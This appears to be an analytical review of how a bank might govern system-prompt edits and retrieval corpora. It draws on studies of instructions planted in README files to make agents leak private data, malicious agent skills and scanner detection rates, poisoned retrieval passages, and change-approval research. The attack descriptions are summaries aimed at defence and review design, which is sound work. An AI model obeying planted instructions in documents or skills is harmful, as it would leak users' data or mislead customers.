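There seem to be no experiments in which people review edits to a company's system prompt. The nearest evidence comes from people reading documents that contain planted text. In *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), 15 people at a European university each reviewed three README files, which explain how to install and use software. The researchers had planted instructions meant to make an AI agent leak private data. None of the 45 reviews identified them. In 24 reviews the reader did not comment on the planted text, in 18 the reader criticised only its grammar or phrasing, and in three the reader vaguely sensed something inappropriate.

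The researchers had asked for suggestions to make the files clearer, so a reviewer looking for attacks might do much better. The sample was also small. Even if 18% of people could spot such an instruction, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in 20.

This result applies more to documents than to prompts. A manager who skims a new help article for clarity is in much the same position as these readers. For a prompt edit, the bank's software can highlight the changed lines, so the reviewer doesn't have to find them among thousands of other words.

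Experience may not help much against subtle attacks. Qian asked three people who had edited Wikipedia whether planted passages would survive the site's first check of new pages. They expected 78% of Qian's passages to survive, compared with 34% of those made by the *PoisonedRAG* method and 12% of those made by an older method. A filter using GPT-4 flagged 14.2% of Qian's documents, almost the same share as the ten human annotators flagged in the main experiment.

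### Whether models notice it

Researchers have tested models as reviewers on a much larger scale by having them review agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with program code, that an AI agent loads to carry out a task. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) point out in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* that a malicious command in a skill sits among legitimate ones and carries the same authority. The same is true of a bad line in a system prompt.

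In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 read skills and judge whether they were malicious. It caught 72.1% of the malicious skills in the main test and 42.8% in a test using other sources, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones in both. Letting it reason for longer didn't help, but showing it eight labelled examples raised the detection rates to 87.9% and 60.4%. Without those examples, it would have had to flag 91% of the harmless skills to catch 99% of the malicious ones in the main test.

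A small model that Huang and colleagues trained for the task caught over 95% of malicious skills in both tests, but it also flagged 36% of harmless skills from the new sources. Some of those harmless skills had malicious counterparts that differed only in their commands. For example, one skill reports free disk space and its counterpart deletes files. The trained model flagged all 90 harmless versions and all 90 malicious ones, while GPT-5.5 flagged none of the harmless ones.

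Harmful wording is harder to detect than harmful code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. One of the better scanners caught 99% of attacks carried out in code but only 75% of those carried out through instructions. It caught 36% of the instructions that put false or biased content into an agent's answers, which are the closest match to a planted fraud-line number. The scanner with the best overall score caught 98.4% of all malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones.

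Telling the reviewer what to look for seems to matter a great deal. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), a model that followed a structured security assessment classified all 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills correctly, while a model without that structure missed 26% of the malicious ones. With only 22 harmless skills in the test, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 13%. The README experiment also supports giving reviewers a specific question. When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether each file was safe, it flagged nine in ten of those with a planted instruction and none of the harmless ones, though it caught only three in ten when the instruction was behind a link. The human readers answered a different question, so the comparison doesn't show that models are better reviewers than people.

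All these experiments concern text that somebody wrote to do harm. The two-sentence limit contains nothing hostile, so a detector of malicious instructions would be right not to flag it.

### Why reading an edit is a poor guide to its effects

Reading a system prompt can reveal contradictions. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) had language models read the system prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings for $0.27. A separate analysis of Claude Code's prompt using fixed rules found 21 conflicts or overlaps. Four were direct contradictions between an instruction to use a to-do list tool all the time and instructions never to use it while saving or submitting code. Mason judged that a simple program could have detected 20 of the 21.

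Mason also argues that a model can't be relied on to find contradictions in its own prompt, because it resolves them silently as it works. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. There is also no record of anyone checking the 152 findings one by one. Mason wrote in the first version of the paper that people had reviewed them all, but withdrew that statement in October 2026 after an external review and an audit of the stored data. This is a small example of independent review exposing an error that the author's own checks had missed.

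Predicting behaviour is much harder than finding contradictions. Mason (2026), in *Imperative Interference*, translated the Claude Code prompt into three languages and tested whether four models still followed its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed the restriction on the to-do tool every time when the prompt was in English and never when it was in Mandarin. Gemini Flash 2.0 did the opposite. Removing single instructions made Haiku follow the English prompt less well overall, but mostly improved its compliance in Spanish. The test used only 22 questions, with three runs each, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a bilingual reviewer could have confirmed that the translations were accurate without foreseeing these results.

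Past experience with similar edits is also an unreliable guide. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) analysed about 20,000 results from prompts that software had revised step by step, and found that the same kind of edit was associated with different changes in performance on different groups of tasks. Trying one or two questions isn't a proper test either, because people who aren't AI experts often generalise too far from single examples, according to earlier research reviewed in *What's the Difference?* (2025).

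A reviewer who only reads the March edit can therefore judge what the product manager intended and whether the new line contradicts an old one, but probably can't tell which answers will get worse. The reviewer would be more useful writing test questions. Someone who handles account closures every day would think of the fourteen-day rule, and a test could show whether the shorter answers leave it out. Anthropic and OpenAI both released harmful changes that had passed tests that didn't check for those harms, so having a second person choose test questions may be more useful than having them read the edit.

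### Whether a different reviewer finds different faults

Models are often bad at correcting their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how often models corrected errors in their own output with how often they corrected the same errors in someone else's. The gap, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5%. But adding a single word that models use to begin a correction reduced it by 89.3% on average. The models could already find the errors, so much of the benefit of a new reviewer may come from looking at the work afresh.

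Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether independent review catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The model scored only slightly higher when it reviewed them in a new session than in the session where it had written them, and the difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.4, from another company, was not significantly better either.

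Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. Of all the errors that either found, both found only 41%. A Claude review in a new session plus a GPT-5.4 review therefore caught 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

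Song had to exclude some records of doubtful origin and could not fully verify the rest of the Claude reviews. The errors were also planted, so they didn't come from the writer's own misunderstandings, which are the faults a writer is most likely to miss again on review. The experiment may therefore understate the value of a different reviewer. Even the best pair missed more than four errors in ten, so two approvals don't prove that a change is safe.

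### What happened when software teams added approvals

Many software companies send changes to a change advisory board, a committee of managers and specialists from outside the team. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes an analysis of surveys from 2014 to 2017, which found that approval by an outside body was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

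In 2019, DORA, the research programme behind those surveys, similarly found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with fewer failed changes. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, still relies on that 2019 report. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* adds that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. That figure is partly circular, because DORA counts speed as part of performance and approvals take time.

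Other research broadly agrees. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with much better availability, meaning that systems were working when people needed them, but that sending every change to a board was not. According to notes on sysdesign-wiki, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed about a million changes at financial firms and found that boards approved over 90% of the major ones they saw. Some boards rejected nothing in 2019. The notes conclude that such a board filters out no risk, but this is too strong, since staff may fix or withdraw a weak change before it reaches the board.

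These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for automating releases, acknowledges that companies sometimes create a board after a series of failures. If only the teams with the most fragile systems get boards, a board could prevent some failures and still appear useless in a survey.

Approval did badly in these findings when it came from people far from the work, who may not understand what a change will do. That is not evidence against independence. DORA recommends that a colleague review every change, with the approval recorded in the team's software, alongside automated tests. A colleague who did not write the change and can block it is independent in the sense that matters here. The 2026 American guidance on model risk (SR 26-2) similarly puts the rigour of a review ahead of the reviewer's place in the organisation.

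The evidence on release size applies directly to prompts. DORA found that slow approvals lead teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. According to the software vendor Kosli, the FCA also found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. If a committee approved the bank's prompt edits once a month, ten might go live together, and if the answers about account closure then got worse, nobody would know which edit was responsible.

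DORA's alternative to heavy approval applies less well to prompts, because it depends on detecting failures quickly after release. Faulty software often crashes or shows an error, but an assistant that leaves out the fourteen-day rule appears to work normally. The bank may not find out for months, so checks before release matter more for prompts than for most software. Those checks have to include running the prompt, because nobody can reliably tell what a line of a prompt will do by reading it, as a programmer often can with a line of code.

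### Stopping unauthorised and self-interested changes

Independent review has a clearer advantage when the problem is the author's motive. In February 2025, an employee added an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources critical of the company's owner. Anyone reading it could see that the company shouldn't give such an instruction, without having to predict the model's behaviour.

An author's own tests offer no protection here, because they measure whether the prompt does what the author wants. A product manager whose bonus depends on short conversations could add a line discouraging the assistant from mentioning the complaints procedure. Her tests would then show that conversations about complaints got shorter, as she intended.

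A written rule isn't enough, as xAI learned in May 2025 when someone got around its review process. The bank's software should block the release of a prompt until a second person has approved that exact text. The bank must apply the same control to the code that assembles the model's input. Two people could still collude, but no one could release an unapproved change alone. Companies can't count the bad edits that employees decided not to attempt, so the case for this control is based mainly on reasoning and a few incidents.

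Review by a colleague is a weak safeguard when the whole team, or the company's leadership, wants the questionable instruction. The reviewer then needs a different manager and different incentives, or has to come from outside the company.

### Who answers for a change

An approval can clarify or obscure who is responsible. If a board approves nearly everything, the author can point to the board's approval, and the board can say it relied on the author's tests. A change log that records the author and the test results provides much of the accountability without a reviewer.

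A reviewer's approval is more useful when it is specific. If the bank recorded that Priya Shah from the closures team approved the March edit after reading 40 answers about early closure, it could later ask why those answers didn't reveal the problem. An investigator would learn very little from "Approved by the AI committee".

Accountability is hardest to establish when several organisations share a system. Mushkani describes public bodies that use a vendor's prompts on another company's model and have no record of how either affects the results. Mushkani proposes that the contract name the prompt version and include commitments on how the vendor will respond to incidents. A bank that buys its assistant could ask for the same terms.

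### The case for full validation

A bank that validates only the underlying model hasn't checked the whole assistant, which is what customers use. Sharma of Citi therefore wants banks to validate both the generative AI system and each application built on it as models. The bank would then not need to argue over whether a prompt counts as part of a model. The validation team already has trained staff, an inventory and the authority to stop a release, whereas a new committee for prompts would have to acquire all three.

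In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma argues that validation can expose risks such as made-up statements, and so show a bank where it needs other controls, even though it can't be exhaustive. This is Sharma's answer to the objection that nobody can validate these models. Sharma also sees a practical reason for banks to start now, because American supervisors based their 2011 guidance on what banks were already doing and may do so again for generative AI.

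Another objection is that validation is too slow for a prompt that changes every week. Sharma largely concedes this in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (March 2026), arguing that generative AI undermines the assumptions behind one-off validation and periodic review. Sharma calls instead for continuous oversight and prompts that auditors can inspect. Read this way, the proposal is compatible with quick checks for small edits.

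The paper also reports a pilot using 100 excerpts from financial risk documents, in which "structured governance" reduced the rate of made-up statements from 14.2% to 3.1%. The pilot used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and tested the governance measures together, so it doesn't show how much independent validation contributed. *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management* provides some evidence that formal validation is feasible. It describes the validation of a language model that reduces false alerts when a bank checks customers against sanctions lists, and proposes measures such as how much results vary between prompts. Neither paper compares the faults validators found with those good testing by the developers would have found.

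### The case for lighter control

Opponents of full validation point out that prompt edits are frequent and easy to reverse, and that automated tests detect their effects better than a committee does. The software evidence supports the claim about committees. But the person who edits the prompt usually chooses the test questions too, and nobody will reverse the edit until someone notices the fault. If 50 customers a day ask about closing an account and the bank takes 30 days to notice the missing condition, 1,500 people may have had an incomplete answer before anyone restores the old prompt. Having a colleague add a few test questions on the day of the edit takes little work by comparison.

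Urgent safety fixes are a stronger argument against slow review. If OpenAI had waited a week to approve its emergency edit to reduce flattery, the harm would have lasted longer. DORA advises organisations to make the normal process fast and reliable enough to use in emergencies too. For a bank, this could mean having a second person on call who can read the fix and run a short test within the hour. The fix should also expire after, say, two days unless it has passed the full test. Otherwise a hurried edit can become permanent because nobody goes back to test it.

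The opponents also argue that documents change too fast for review. Outside reviewers therefore can't check each document, but they can still check the rules for admitting documents to the corpus.

### The case for outside scrutiny

A company's own reviewers may share its interests, but publishing its prompts lets people who don't share them look for problems. Neumann and colleagues used the public record of Grok's prompts to trace edits made during July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On July 12, it added one permitting politically incorrect responses. They also found that Anthropic's published prompts changed within months from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of that kind. Without published prompts, users could only have guessed why answers changed.

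Neumann and colleagues list three reasons for companies' secrecy: the risk of prompt injection, the protection of proprietary methods and the danger that users will learn to get around safety rules. Leaks make secrecy imperfect, but a bank still shouldn't publish how its assistant recognises fraud. Mushkani suggests releasing information in stages, so an organisation could publish a change log while restricting access to sensitive text.

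Outside scrutiny usually begins after release, so it can end harm sooner but not prevent it. It also depends on a complete record and on people who care enough to read it. Grok's prompt attracts readers because Grok has millions of users and a famous owner, but few members of the public would study a savings assistant's prompt. The bank would probably learn more by giving an auditor or a consumer organisation access to the prompt, the change log and a sample of answers.

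### Four changes under a tiered rule

A tiered rule assigns reviewers according to the harm a change could do and the knowledge needed to recognise that harm. DORA warns against giving every change the same approval process, partly because reviewers then have less time for the changes that need careful thought. The bank could apply such a rule to four changes as follows.

| Change | Who approves it | What they need to see |
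|---|---|---|
| A friendlier tone | A colleague in the product team | A regression test with no lost facts or conditions |
| A new refusal rule | A fraud specialist and someone from the complaints team | Results on safe and unsafe requests that the author has not seen |
| A daily update to policy documents | A second person in the department that owns the document | A match with the official record, and new answers to the affected questions |
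| Opening the corpus to outside contributors | The validation and security teams, either of which can refuse | Attacks with planted documents, and a tested way to shut off contributions |

**A friendlier tone.** The product manager wants the assistant to sound less formal. Sending this edit to the validation team would add delay with little benefit, because a regression test can find the likely faults. The colleague's main job is to check that the edit changes only tone. The two-sentence limit restricts what an answer can contain, though it might also look like a matter of style. Someone who knows the products should review any edit of that kind, and any tone edit that makes the assistant drop conditions or refuse more requests in the test.

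Suppose that after a wave of scams, a bank's product team wants its assistant to refuse questions about sending money to a new payee. The rule may protect some customers, but it would also turn away people who want to pay their rent. The product team shouldn't settle that trade-off alone. A fraud specialist knows what scammers ask for, and someone from the complaints team knows what legitimate customers need. Both should write test requests and keep them from whoever writes the rule. If the scam is spreading that day, the bank can release the rule under the emergency procedure and finish the review before the emergency release expires.

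**A daily update to policy documents.** The savings department uploads a new fee schedule that takes effect immediately. A reviewer could catch a mistyped charge, but customers will hear the old charge until the review is finished. Suppose a share *p* of uploads contains a serious error, the reviewer catches a share *r* of those errors, and an error would otherwise go unnoticed for *D* days. If a wrong answer does equal harm in either case, the review is worthwhile when it delays the release by less than

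*p* × *r* × *D*

With *p* = 2%, *r* = 80% and *D* = 10 days, this is 0.16 days, or just under four hours. A colleague in the same department can check the figures against the official tariff in ten minutes, but waiting for a committee that meets on Thursdays would do more harm than good. If the bank sets the new charge a month in advance, it can finish the review before the change takes effect, so the delay does not harm customers.

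The validation team approves this procedure once, as it would a change control plan, and later checks a sample of uploads to see whether the department is following it.

The bank wants to let independent financial advisers add articles that the assistant can search. A rule that covers only edits to text would miss this decision, because neither the documents nor the prompt have changed yet. But the decision opens a curated corpus to outsiders, and people with a reason to mislead customers will be able to add articles to it.

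Public collections of agent skills show how review errors add up at scale, though they attract different attackers than system prompts and retrieval corpora do. Guo and colleagues cite a campaign that uploaded 1,184 malicious skills to one marketplace, and reports that daily submissions to major platforms grew from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. At 500 submissions a day, the best scanner in their tests would wrongly flag about 117 harmless ones. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) cites a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. GPT-5.5 is a more cautious reviewer, but at the rates it achieved in the main *SkillScreen* test, it would catch about 113 of those malicious skills, miss 44 and wrongly flag nearly 700 harmless ones.

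Checking contributors may work better than reading everything they write. Two accounts were responsible for 81% of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, so verifying identities and limiting uploads from new accounts could have stopped much of the harm. The validation and security teams should insist on such limits, plant their own false documents to test the system, and prevent it from using outside articles to answer questions about charges, payments and the fraud line. Both teams need the power to refuse content, because the product team wants more of it and has the least reason to look for ways it could be abused.
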